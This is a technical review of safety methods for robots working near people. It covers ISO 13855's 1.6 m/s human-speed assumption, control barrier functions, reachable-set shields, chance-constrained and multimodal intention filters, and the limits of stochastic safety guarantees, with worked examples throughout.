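ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards around machines, supplies the walking speed. It is based on the 1998 European standard EN 999, according to *From theory to safe implementation*, an interview published by the safety-sensor maker SICK. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by the manufacturer Pilz, gives the 2024 edition's speeds as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for the arms and hands. If the distance calculated with 2.0 m/s is above 0.5 m, the designer may recalculate it with 1.6 m/s, but the result must be at least 0.5 m.

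The same number was used earlier in the United States as a hand speed. Garnett, Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, trace it to an experiment that Löbl published in 1935. Five men released the levers of a simulated press and reached for a target plate a total of 79 times. The fastest reached 1.58 m/s, which Löbl rounded up to 1.6 and considered to be about the human maximum. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) added the value to its press rules in 1974. Garnett (2017), in *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant*, notes that American standards bodies later adopted it for robotic systems. The matching numbers do not prove that ISO's walking speed has the same origin.

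Later experiments measured faster hand movements. In a 1987 study of 60 industrial workers, which Garnett and colleagues review, workers in their twenties could exceed 2.0 m/s. Garnett and colleagues then tested 60 students aged 19 to 30 with motion-capture cameras. When the students reached from buttons at waist height, the 95th percentile was 1.51 m/s, so 1.6 m/s covered more than 95% of them. When they reached from buttons at shoulder height, the 95th percentile was 2.825 m/s, and 1.6 m/s covered fewer than 10%. The students had practised the movement and were told to move quickly, so these are speeds people can reach rather than speeds they typically use at work.

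Suppose a hand is 0.6 m from the robot. With v_h = 1.6 m/s, the formula allows the robot to approach at 0.13 m/s. If the hand instead moves toward the robot at 2.825 m/s, the two meet just as the robot stops, because the hand's extra speed uses up the 0.25 m meant for sensing errors.

ISO (2024) describes the speeds in ISO 13855 as "time tested and proven in practical experience". It excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. The model therefore does not cover someone who runs to catch a falling part or trips toward the robot.

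ISO 10218-2 narrows the scope further, to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes service robots, household products, healthcare, places open to the public, and the hazards of driving an arm around on a mobile platform. A company that uses the speed formula for a delivery robot in a shopping street is therefore using a number from a standard that does not apply there.

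The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, and only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. ISO has started a new project, *Basic human locomotion speed for ergonomic design*. According to its summary, machinery may not stop in time if its safety features are not matched to the upper limit of human speed. The first part, now being drafted, defines how to measure normal, steady walking, so it will not give an upper bound on running speed.

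### A barrier function with measured acceleration

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use the separation rule to build a barrier function for a UR10e, an industrial arm that they mounted on the ceiling. A stereo camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, and the controller runs 500 times a second. For each pair of points, one on the robot and one on the person, it predicts the smallest distance between them during an emergency stop. In the notation used here,

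φ = C − d_pred,

where d_pred is the predicted smallest distance.

To find d_pred, the program assumes that the robot keeps its speed for 0.15 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², and that the person's acceleration toward the robot stays at its latest measured value until the robot stops. The smallest distance must then occur at the start, at the end, or when the two have the same velocity, so the program can calculate it from a formula. The constraint φ̇ ≤ −γφ then limits the robot's acceleration.

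They compared three controllers:

- Method I applies the constraint to a standard path-following controller, which may leave the path to avoid the person.
- Method II can also slow down along the path, and it penalizes deviations from it.
- The baseline follows the path exactly and applies the formula for v_max, with v_h fixed at 1.6 m/s.

Each controller ran for 15,000 seconds in simulation, with the same recorded human movements and the same pick-and-place task.

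| Result in simulation | Method I | Method II | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 994 | 789 | 41 |
| Waypoints reached | 62.91% | 92.91% | 100% |
| Average speed relative to the planned speed | Not applicable | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Average path error | 3.84 cm | 1.43 cm | Not reported |

The baseline took about six minutes per lap, and Method II took about 19 seconds. Method I was even faster, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swung into the operator's workspace. Parma and colleagues report that Method II reduced path error by 63% in simulation. On the real arm, it reduced the average error by about half, from 2.32 cm to 1.13 cm.

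Method II also limits how far each joint may stray from the planned path. The limit printed in the paper is 4.43 radians (about 254°) for the first two joints and a multiple of that for the others. If the figure is correct, the limit hardly restricts the arm, and the smaller path errors must come mainly from penalizing deviations and letting the arm slow down.

A plot by Parma and colleagues from a test on the real arm shows several intervals with φ above zero, though they do not count safety violations. In some of these intervals, the arm was moving away from the person. In others, it was still moving toward the person because φ had risen faster than the controller predicted and the arm could not reverse in time. Their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety therefore depends on assumptions that did not hold throughout this test. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing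 C.

When no command satisfies the constraints, the robot brakes as hard as it can. If the solver is too slow, the robot repeats its previous command, which happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second.

### Whether the new assumption is weaker

Parma and colleagues present the fixed-speed rule as too conservative and replace it with a prediction based on measurements. For anyone who stays below 1.6 m/s, the prediction relies on a stronger assumption, because it allows only for motion in which the person's current acceleration stays constant, whereas the fixed bound allows for every motion up to that speed.

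When a person stands still 1 m from the robot, their measured speed and acceleration are zero, so φ ≤ 0 permits the robot to approach at up to 1.60 m/s, compared with 0.56 m/s under the fixed bound. If the person then accelerates toward the robot at 2 m/s², they collide after 0.56 s with the robot still moving at 0.57 m/s, even if it starts full braking after its normal reaction time. Under the fixed bound, the robot would have stopped 0.71 m away.

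Parma and colleagues expect C to cover unpredicted changes in acceleration during the stop. From 0.56 m/s the stop is short, and it would take an unpredicted change of 3.5 m/s² to use up the 0.25 m. From 1.6 m/s the stop lasts 0.79 s, and a change of 0.8 m/s² is enough. A faster robot can therefore tolerate less error in the human model. Recomputing the prediction 500 times a second helps only if the robot can still stop in time after the camera registers the change.

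Measuring a person's motion helps when they move faster than the 1.6 m/s the fixed rule assumes. If a person runs toward the robot at a steady 2.5 m/s from 1 m away, the new function limits the robot to 0.31 m/s, while the fixed rule still allows 0.56 m/s. A designer could use the higher of the measured speed and 1.6 m/s, but most of the extra laps would probably disappear.

Acceleration is also hard to measure. At 30 frames a second, a 1 mm error in one frame changes an unsmoothed estimate by 1.8 m/s². Smoothing reduces this error but delays the estimate, and the delay matters most when the person has just begun to move.

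The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from measuring acceleration. The baseline had to assume that the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s, and it could not leave its path. A baseline using the measured speed in the same formula would have separated these effects. Also, the simulated people followed recordings, so they could not react to a robot that left its path.

### The places a person could reach

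The separation formula reduces the encounter to one distance and two speeds. Reachability analysis accounts for the geometry by computing the set of positions that each part of the person's body could occupy before the robot stops. These sets are usually impossible to compute exactly, so the program uses larger ones that are certain to contain them.

Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield, a safety filter for robot arms, takes this approach. It builds on *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022). In its contact-free form, each control cycle works as follows:

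1. The program plans one time step of the intended motion, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
2. It represents the robot's links and the person's body parts as capsules. It enlarges each body capsule by the distance that part could cover at 1.6 m/s, with allowances for measurement error and delay.
3. If no robot capsule can touch a body capsule at any time up to the end of the stop, the robot executes the intended step.
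4. Otherwise, the robot executes the last stopping motion that passed this check.

The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and makes a new move only if a verified stop follows it. It therefore always has a safe command left, as long as the person's speed and the errors in sensing and motor control stay within their bounds. A humanoid in mid-stride could not use the same proof, because it cannot simply freeze.

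Unlike the quadratic program, this check gives a yes-or-no answer. If the check fails, the robot brakes along its path instead of making a small sideways correction. This makes its motion easier to predict and avoids the swerving of Method I, but the robot also waits when it could have gone around.

The sets distinguish between body parts and directions of motion, so a robot moving its hand away from a person's arm need not slow down just because the person's torso is nearby. Thumm and colleagues report that methods of this kind let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away. At 1.6 m/s, the person's hand crosses 0.2 m in 0.125 s, so the robot must move slowly enough to stop in less time than that.

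The assumption about hands is weakest at such distances. Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 1.6 m/s for every body part, but the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 sets 2.0 m/s for the upper limbs at short range, and many students in the press experiment were even faster. At 2.0 m/s, a hand crosses 0.2 m in 0.1 s. A designer can use different limits for the hands and the torso without changing the proof, but a higher limit for the hands means the robot has to slow down earlier.

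*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) uses reachable sets to filter diffusion policies, learned controllers that generate robot motions from human demonstrations. It assumes limits on a person's acceleration as well as their speed. With only a speed limit of 1.6 m/s, a person could cover 0.60 m during a 0.38 s stop. If the person also starts from rest and accelerates at no more than 5 m/s², the distance falls to 0.35 m. The smaller reachable set lets the robot move faster near someone standing still, but the designer has to justify a second limit, and the robot needs the person's current speed.

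### Frequent stops and frozen robots

The main objection to worst-case models is that they stop the robot too often. In Parma and colleagues' simulation, the fixed-speed rule cut the robot's average speed to 15% of the planned speed. Thumm and colleagues consider earlier methods with formal guarantees too conservative for close collaboration. They instead allow contact when the robot is moving slowly enough not to injure the person.

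Extra caution can also lead people to remove the protection. A company whose robot completes 41 laps instead of 789 has a strong incentive to reduce v_h, shorten the assumed reaction time or put the robot back in a cage. These changes can make the installation less safe than it would be under a less demanding rule that its operators left on.

In a crowd, the robot may be unable to move. With the values used above and v_h = 1.6 m/s, a robot must stand still whenever someone is within 0.49 m. To pass between two people, it therefore needs an opening at least 0.98 m wider than itself. People walk through much narrower gaps because they expect each other to make room, but a worst-case model cannot include that expectation.

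The freezing robot problem gets worse the further ahead the robot plans. After 2 s, a person walking at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of radius 3.2 m, which has an area of about 32 m². A planner that has to avoid every such circle will find no route through a busy station. SARA shield needs to check only the next step and the stop that follows, so the regions people could reach in that time stay small. The robot can then use gaps that are open now, but it can't tell from this check which gaps will stay open. It may move forward, stop when someone comes near and then be unable to continue.

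A stopped robot can also be a hazard in a crowd. Stopping an arm in a factory cell delays production, but when a delivery robot stops in a doorway, the people behind it are blocked and may push past it or step around it into traffic. The separation rule does not account for either response.

The argument for a worst-case model is that it alone needs no statistics about people. A bound on human speed covers a distracted worker, a visitor and someone deliberately testing the robot, without an estimate of how common each is. If the bound and the other assumptions hold, the guarantee covers the whole interaction rather than a single control step.

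Choosing the bound still requires evidence about people, as the history of the 1.6 m/s hand speed shows. A higher bound covers more people but slows the robot further. To allow for a person running at 3 m/s, the robot in the example would have to slow to 0.22 m/s at 1 m from the person and stay still within 0.70 m. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces SARA shield's worst-case sets with statistical margins, which permit a chosen rate of error.

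## Gaussian motion and several possible intentions

A worst-case filter guards against a sudden lunge even when the person has been strolling at a steady speed for a minute. A probabilistic human model also describes how likely each motion is. The designer can then accept a small, stated chance that the constraint fails so that the robot works faster the rest of the time.

### Chance constraints

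Suppose the robot in the corridor expects the person to keep roughly the same velocity. Its forecast for the person's acceleration is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A Gaussian gives every acceleration some probability, however large, so no command satisfies φ̇ ≤ ξ with certainty. The designer therefore uses a chance constraint:

P(φ̇ ≤ ξ) ≥ 1 − ε,

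where ε is the accepted probability of failure at one control step.

Since φ̇ is linear in the person's motion, it is Gaussian too. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the forecast, which contains the variance of each predicted quantity and the correlations between their errors. The standard deviation of φ̇ is then s = √(∇φᵀΣ∇φ), and the chance constraint becomes

L_fφ + L_gφ·u + z·s ≤ ξ.

Here L_fφ uses the mean forecast, and z is chosen so that a Gaussian quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations with probability ε. The inequality is still linear in u, so the filter can use the same quadratic program as before.

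In the corridor state from the earlier examples, the gap is 1 m, the closing speed is 0.8 m/s and k = 1. Under the constant-velocity assumption, the robot had to brake at 1.7 m/s². If σ is 0.2 m/s² and z is 3, the margin adds 0.6 m/s², so the robot brakes at 2.3 m/s². If σ is 0.3 m/s² and z is unchanged, it would have to brake at 2.6 m/s², which is more than its motors can deliver.

### The safe exploration algorithm

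The original safe set algorithm uses a constant margin for errors in the human model. In *Safe Exploration* (2015), Liu and Tomizuka replaced it with a margin that grows and shrinks with the robot's uncertainty about the person. They called the result the safe exploration algorithm.

Liu derives the margin from a forecast of the person's state at the next time step, a Gaussian with mean x̂ and covariance X. The constraint has to hold for every state in the ellipsoid

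(x_H − x̂)ᵀ X⁻¹ (x_H − x̂) ≤ 9,

whose surface lies three standard deviations from the mean. The substitution x_H − x̂ = X^(1/2)·y turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 3. Over a ball, a linear function reaches its maximum at the radius times the length of its gradient. The largest unexpected rise in φ during the step is therefore 3√(∇φᵀX∇φ). Dividing by the length of the step, t_s, gives a rate:

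λ = (3/t_s)·√(∇φᵀX∇φ) + λ₀,

where the constant λ₀ covers other errors. The filter requires φ to fall faster by λ. Liu also adds λt_s to φ itself, so the filter starts to act earlier when the forecast is uncertain.

At 20 control steps a second, a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s in the person's predicted speed gives a margin of (3/0.05) × 0.01 = 0.6 in the corridor, ignoring the much smaller position error. When a person has just come into view, the standard deviation might be 0.05 m/s. The margin is then 3.0, and no command satisfies the constraint at this distance.

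Liu compared the two algorithms on a simulated vehicle that had to stay at least 3 units away from a simulated person, whom a volunteer steered in real time on a trackpad. With the constant margin, the vehicle accelerated at once and then had to slow down, and its speed profile was jagged. With the changing margin, it waited about 50 time steps until its forecast had improved and then moved more smoothly. Both versions kept the required distance. Liu calls the old behaviour "move and modify" and the new one "move only if confident". The comparison shows only one encounter, and Liu tuned the noise settings used to compute the covariance by hand.

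In a second simulation, several volunteers steered people around a robot. The robot's speed jumped when it first detected a person who had been hidden behind another, because its forecast for a newly detected person was very uncertain.

### When three standard deviations give 99.7%

Liu sets ε = 0.003 because 99.7% of a Gaussian lies within three standard deviations of its mean. That figure holds in one dimension, but the person in the vehicle simulation has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. A 3σ ellipsoid contains 98.9% of a Gaussian in two dimensions and only 93.9% in four. The ellipsoid needs a radius of about 4.0σ to contain 99.7% in four dimensions.

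The 3σ margin is still large enough because the filter only needs φ̇, a single number, to stay below a limit, whether or not the person's state stays inside the ellipsoid. Errors that make φ fall faster are harmless, so only one tail of the distribution matters. Three standard deviations therefore cover 99.87% of errors, and 2.75 would be enough for 99.7%. In the corridor, the robot brakes at 2.25 m/s² with the exact 2.75σ margin, at 2.30 with the 3σ margin, and at its limit of 2.50 with the 4σ ellipsoid.

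These percentages apply only if the covariance matches the robot's real prediction errors. The table shows how quickly the probability falls when the forecast is wrong.

| Forecast | Probability that a 3σ margin is enough |
|---|---|
| Correct | 99.87% |
| Mean is one standard deviation too optimistic | 97.7% |
| Real standard deviation is twice the assumed one | 93.3% |
| Mean and standard deviation are correct, but the errors are not Gaussian | At least 90% |

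The last row follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set a margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. For ε = 0.003 this is 18.2 standard deviations, or 3.6 m/s² of extra braking in the corridor. The 3σ margin is smaller mostly because it assumes that large deviations are as rare as a Gaussian implies. A person who stumbles or turns back for a forgotten tool may not fit that assumption.

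### A person who may go left or right

Suppose a person walking toward the robot will step aside at about 1 m/s, to the left or right with equal probability, and the sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s in either direction. A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance is centred on walking straight ahead, which the person will almost never do. Its standard deviation is about 1 m/s, so a 3σ margin protects against sideways speeds of up to 3 m/s, although the person will rarely exceed 1.3 m/s.

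The same method can give too little protection when the intentions are not equally likely. If the person goes right 99% of the time, the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.98 m/s to the right and a standard deviation of 0.22 m/s. Its 3σ range runs from 0.31 to 1.65 m/s to the right, which excludes every step to the left. The constraint then fails in about 1% of cases instead of the intended 0.3%.

A robot could instead pick the most likely intention and use only its Gaussian, as Pandya and colleagues do when they use the safe exploration algorithm as a baseline. If there are two equally likely intentions, the robot then ignores one that has a 50% chance of being correct.

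### One constraint per intention

Pandya and colleagues' multimodal safe set algorithm keeps a separate Gaussian for each intention θ_i, with mean m_i and covariance Σ_i. Each intention gives one constraint:

L_gφ·u ≤ ξ − ∇φᵀm_i − k_i·s_i, where s_i = √(∇φᵀΣ_i∇φ).

The mean m_i includes the robot's own drift, and k_i is the number of standard deviations covered for that intention. The left-hand side is the same in every constraint, because the person's intention does not change how the robot's motors affect φ. The boundaries are therefore parallel, and a command that satisfies the strictest constraint satisfies them all. The filter still solves a quadratic program with one linear constraint.

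The overall probability of safety is an average over the intentions, weighted by how likely each is:

Σ P(θ_i)·p(k_i) ≥ 1 − ε,

where p(k_i) is the probability that the person's motion stays within k_i standard deviations if θ_i is the true intention.

The naive version of the algorithm uses the same k for every intention, for example 3. It satisfies the condition whatever the probabilities are, but an intention with a probability of one in a million restricts the robot as much as a likely one. The optimised version treats ε as a budget. It allows a larger risk under an unlikely intention, or under one that requires hard braking, and a smaller risk under the others. To choose the values of k_i, a numerical solver minimizes

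max over i, j of (μ_i − μ_j) + ‖k‖, where μ_i = ∇φᵀm_i + k_i·s_i,

subject to the probability condition. The first term pulls the constraints toward each other, so that no single intention is much stricter than the rest. The second keeps all the margins small.

The two terms can conflict, so the solution is not always the least cautious one. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Safe Control with Multi-Modal Uncertainty* that the least cautious constraint uses the whole risk budget and makes the right-hand sides equal for all intentions. If one were stricter than the others, the designer could lower its k_i and raise another, giving the robot more freedom at the same overall risk. The program can therefore find the k_i values in only a few steps by binary search, trying a value of k₁, calculating the others from it, checking the total probability and adjusting k₁.

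Suppose the person in the corridor will either keep walking at the same speed or slow down at 1 m/s² to stop at a shelf, with σ = 0.2 m/s² in both cases. At the mean acceleration for each case, the robot needs to brake at 1.7 m/s² if the person keeps walking and 0.7 m/s² if they stop. With ε = 0.003, the required braking depends on how likely the person is to stop.

| Probability that the person keeps walking | Naive, k = 3 | Budget split with k_i ≥ 0 | Exact calculation |
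|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.30 m/s² | 2.23 m/s² | 2.19 m/s² |
| 1% | 2.30 m/s² | 1.91 m/s² | 1.80 m/s² |
| 0.2% | 2.30 m/s² | 1.70 m/s² | 1.32 m/s² |

A filter that used only the most likely intention would brake at 1.3 m/s² in all three rows. In the first row, it would meet the constraint only about 61% of the time.

The last two columns differ because both papers count errors in both directions and use no negative k_i. The budget split therefore covers the average motion under every intention, even one with probability below ε. The exact calculation adds up the one-sided probabilities and can leave such an intention uncovered. The budget split's extra caution is useful if the probabilities may be wrong.

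A chance constraint also limits how often φ rises too fast, but not by how much. In the last row, a robot braking at 1.32 m/s² meets the target, but φ rises at 0.28 per second if the person keeps walking. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2025) addresses this in a trajectory planner that also uses a mixture of Gaussians. It limits the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average outcome in the worst fraction ε of cases. Applying this limit in the corridor would raise the braking from 1.32 to about 1.6 m/s². The paper also tightens the chance constraint when the means and covariances are estimated from a limited number of samples.

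### Inferring the intention

The budget split needs a probability for each intention. Pandya and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule every time the robot observes an action u_H:

b_new(θ_i) = p(u_H | x, θ_i)·b(θ_i) / Σ_j p(u_H | x, θ_j)·b(θ_j),

where b(θ_i) is the robot's previous probability for the intention. The likelihood p(u_H | x, θ_i) comes from the noisily rational model, in which people usually choose actions that bring them closer to their goal. Its denominator is normally hard to compute because it covers every possible action. Here the quality of an action is a quadratic function of distance and effort, so the integral has an exact formula. To obtain it, Pandya and colleagues leave the robot out of the person's objective and count the person's avoidance of the robot as noise.

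Suppose a shelf and a door are equally likely goals at first, and each action the robot observes is twice as likely if the person is going to the door. The probability of the door rises from 50% to 67% after one observation, 80% after two and 89% after three. If the robot had already reached 99% for the shelf when the person changed course, it would need seven such observations before the door became the more likely goal. Pandya and colleagues plot a run in which the probability of the true goal approached one after about 25 observations. The probability of a wrong goal also rose at first, because that goal lay in the same direction as the true one.

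They regard this slowness as desirable, since one odd movement is weak evidence of where a person is going. But a filter that follows only the most likely intention can fail to keep the person safe during the delay. In one simulated encounter, the person had already turned toward a new goal while the filter still rated the old one most likely. By the time the estimate changed, the robot could no longer avoid coming too close. The optimised algorithm had kept some protection in case the person moved toward the new goal, and the robot was already out of the way.

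The budget split can lose that protection if the robot becomes too certain of one intention. After ten observations that each favour the shelf by a factor of two, the door has a probability of 0.1%, less than ε = 0.3%. A robot using an exact calculation would then stop protecting against the person going to the door, although people change their minds. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum probability for every intention.

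### Two simulations

Pandya and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated wheeled robot and a simulated person with three possible goals. The robot had to stay at least 1 m from the person. They ran each controller from the same 100 initial conditions, for 25 seconds at ten steps a second. The safety rate is the share of time steps in which the robot stayed that far away. They also measured the size of the set of commands the constraint allowed, in units of acceleration times turning rate. The full set has a size of 3,600.

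In one test the robot drove to its own goals, with ε = 0.003. In the other it tried to drive to the person's current position, with ε = 0.03. The second task isn't a realistic job for a robot, but it forces constant close encounters.

| Controller | Own goals: safety rate | Own goals: goals reached | Own goals: allowed set | Following: safety rate | Following: allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
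| No filter | 95.0% | 12.0 | 3,600 | 21.8% | 3,600 |
| Most likely intention only | 99.7% | 11.3 | 1,491 | 90.9% | 1,289 |
| Naive multimodal | 99.8% | 9.85 | 767 | 98.1% | 652 |
| Optimised multimodal | 99.7% | 10.7 | 1,244 | 97.3% | 823 |

The filters differed little in safety in the first test, because the robot kept its distance 95% of the time even without one. The optimised version was clearly more efficient than the naive one, leaving 62% more commands available and reaching about 9% more goals. In the next test, the single-intention filter fell well short of the 97% target, while both multimodal versions met it. The optimised version was very close to the target, as expected of a method that uses its whole budget.

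However, the match with 97% is partly a coincidence. The chance constraint limits how fast φ rises, whereas the safety rate depends on how many steps had a distance below 1 m. A robot can break the constraint and keep its distance, or spend many steps too close after one bad prediction. Consecutive steps are also strongly correlated, so 100 runs provide far less evidence than 25,000 independent steps would. A rate of 97.3% means the robot was too close for an average of 0.7 seconds per run. The averages do not show whether this happened briefly in most runs or for a long time in a few.

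The allowed sets include accelerations of up to 30 m/s² in either direction, about three times the acceleration of gravity. Real robots near people have motors much too weak for such accelerations, so a set that looks large in the table might contain no command they could carry out.

The person was simulated and moved according to the goal-and-repulsion law with Gaussian noise. The robot used the same law to forecast the person's motion, and the true goal was always one of the three on its list. The simulations therefore test whether the algorithm works when its human model is essentially correct.

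### When the true goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so the robot can become confident in a wrong one. Suppose the corridor robot's list contains only two intentions, slowing down at 1 m/s² to stop at the shelf and slowing down at 1.5 m/s² to turn back, but the person is walking to an exit behind the robot and does not slow down. If the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s² in both cases, this behaviour is five standard deviations from the forecast for the shelf and 7.5 from the forecast for turning back. It is almost impossible under either intention, but about six million times as likely if the person is going to the shelf as if they are turning back. After one observation, the robot is practically certain that the person will stop at the shelf.

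The filter then brakes at 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 m/s². The person keeps walking, so φ rises at 0.3 per second, and further observations only strengthen the mistake. Both the optimised and naive versions fail this way because neither has a constraint for the exit.

Leaving an intention off the list does no harm if a listed intention requires at least as much braking. For example, a person heading for an unlisted machine next to the shelf moves much like one heading for the shelf. The omission is dangerous if the missing goal brings the person toward the robot faster than any listed goal does. If people pursue such goals 5% of the time, the method can guarantee the constraint in at most 0.95 × 99.7% = 94.7% of cases.

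A designer could add an intention for "anything else", in which the person's acceleration averages zero and has a large standard deviation of 1 m/s². If this intention has a probability of 5%, the budget requires the constraint to hold 94% of the time under it. The robot would then have to brake at about 3.3 m/s², which is more than its limit, so it would need to keep a larger distance beforehand. Another option is to replace the list of intentions with movements sampled from a learned model, as *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* does for each person in a neighbourhood around the robot. Its tests on recorded crowds covered five scenarios with 100 trials each. The samples can include movements toward goals nobody thought to list, but only if people pursued those goals in the training data.

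### An index that works for every intention

A larger margin helps only if the robot can still satisfy the constraint. In the corridor, a 3σ margin of 0.6 m/s² leaves 1.9 m/s² of the robot's braking for everything else. To cover closing speeds up to 1.6 m/s, k must rise from 2.85 to about 4.8, which makes the filter intervene at 2.8 m instead of 2.2 m. If the list also includes a person who accelerates toward the robot at 0.5 m/s², k must be about 8.7, and the filter intervenes at 3.8 m.

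Wei and colleagues search for an index that is feasible under several intentions at once. Their method samples states, checks whether each has a command that satisfies the chance constraint, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve the shape of φ. It estimates what share of all states is feasible but, unlike the 2022 method by Wei, Kang and colleagues, proves nothing about the states between the samples. If 100,000 random samples all have a safe command, and every share was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that more than 99.99% of states are feasible is above 99.99%.

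The method was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt below 0.1 radians. The uncertainty was in the robot's motor strength, which followed one of two Gaussians, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Both the original tilt rule and a hand-tuned index left many states without a safe command. After the search raised the velocity coefficient from 1.0 to 4.17 and changed two other settings, all 250,000 sampled states had a safe command.

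The remaining 0.01% of states may still matter, because a robot under a safety filter spends much of its time near the edge of the safe set, where infeasible states are most likely. Wei and colleagues suggest sampling the states that the robot visits. The Segway's probabilities were fixed at 80% and 20%, but a robot near people updates its estimate of a person's intention with every observation. An index that is feasible at those probabilities may not be feasible when the less likely intention turns out to be the true one. To be safe, the designer has to check the most demanding intention as if it were certain.

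### From one step to a whole interaction

The 99.7% guarantee applies to each step, and the simulations lasted 250 steps. If the steps are independent, the constraint holds at all of them with probability 0.997²⁵⁰ ≈ 47%, so there is a 53% chance of at least one breach. With ε = 0.03, a breach is almost certain under the same assumption.

A person's movements are correlated from one tenth-of-a-second step to the next. Someone who speeds up unexpectedly usually keeps doing so for several steps, so breaches come in clusters. If all we know is that each step has a 0.3% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one in 250 steps could be anywhere from 0.3% to 75%. Clustering makes an incident-free interaction more likely, but it makes each incident worse because φ rises for longer.

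Mestres and colleagues prove that the 47% holds as a lower limit even without independence, under a stronger condition. The controller must satisfy the per-step constraint with probability 1 − δ from every state in the safe set, whatever happened before. The probability of staying in the set for H steps is then at least (1 − δ)^H. To keep the total risk below ε_total, the designer needs

δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε_total)^(1/H).

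For a total risk of 1% over 250 steps, δ must be about 0.00004. With Gaussian errors, this requires a margin of 3.94 standard deviations, and the robot in the corridor must brake at 2.49 m/s² instead of the 2.25 m/s² needed for 99.7% safety per step. This small increase in braking raises the guaranteed probability of staying safe over all 250 steps from about 47% to 99%. With Cantelli's inequality, the margin would be 158 standard deviations. Checking whether real errors are Gaussian that far from the mean would take hundreds of thousands of observations, since only one in 25,000 lies beyond 3.94 standard deviations.

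A breach of the constraint on φ̇ is also much less serious than a collision. The safe set algorithm enforces the constraint only when φ ≥ 0, so steps in which the person is far away carry little risk. If the filter is active in 50 of the 250 steps, the chance of a breach falls from 53% to 14%. A breach of 0.1 during a single 0.1 s step raises φ only 0.01 above the planned value. In the corridor, φ = 0.01 at the closest approach means a gap of 0.49 m instead of 0.50 m, so contact requires a large or lasting error.

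### What stochastic barrier functions can promise

Gaussian errors generally rule out forward invariance. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a simple example. At each step, a controller chooses a position between −1 and 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 then moves the system away from it. Even with the best choice, which is always zero, the system has about a 32% chance of leaving the interval at each step and only about a 2% chance of staying inside it for ten steps. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that unbounded noise eventually drives any such system out of a bounded set, because sooner or later one disturbance will be large enough.

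An influential theorem for systems that move continuously seemed to give a stronger guarantee. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) applies the proportional rule to the average rate of change of φ, with a correction for the effect of noise on a curved function. According to its Theorem 3, a system that obeys this rule stays safe forever with probability one. Several later papers relied on this result.

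Clark and Fan (2023) showed in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* that the theorem is false. Their counterexample is Brownian motion, a random path that drifts neither up nor down on average. Suppose φ follows such a path, starting at −1, with a standard deviation of 1 after one second. This satisfies the rule, which allows φ to rise on average whenever it is negative. But φ has a 32% chance of rising above zero within one second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds. The original proof divides the path into a series of intervals above and below a threshold. Once Brownian motion reaches a threshold, it crosses it infinitely often in an instant, so those intervals never cover the rest of time.

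So and colleagues also gave a new proof that another type of function, the reciprocal barrier function −1/φ, does keep the system safe with probability one. This function grows without limit as φ approaches zero from below. To keep it finite, the controller has to push φ down with a strength that grows roughly in proportion to 1/|φ|, so halving the distance to the boundary doubles the push. A push that grows only like 1/√|φ| is not enough, even though it also becomes infinite at the boundary. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the control inputs have to be unbounded at the safety boundary, and no real motor can meet this requirement.

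A more attainable goal is to limit the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed time. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) calculates such limits and designs controllers to achieve a chosen limit. Earlier results mostly assumed that φ has a lowest possible value, which suits a distance rule poorly because φ keeps falling as the robot and the person move apart. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) extends the analysis to unbounded safe regions with Gaussian noise. Leaving such a region is not always inevitable, because a robot that can keep moving away from the person faces less risk at each step.

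The upper limit that can be proved on the probability of leaving the safe set depends heavily on which inequality is used. Suppose φ starts at −5, can never fall below −10 and does not rise on average. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality, the standard choice, gives a limit of 50%. Cosner and colleagues use Freedman's inequality, which also depends on the size of the noise. If no step raises φ by more than 1 above its expected value, Freedman's limit is 0.3% when the standard deviation is 0.1 per step. When the standard deviation is 0.5, it is 62%, so Ville's limit is tighter. Cosner and colleagues tested their method on a simulated walking robot that had to pass a fixed obstacle.

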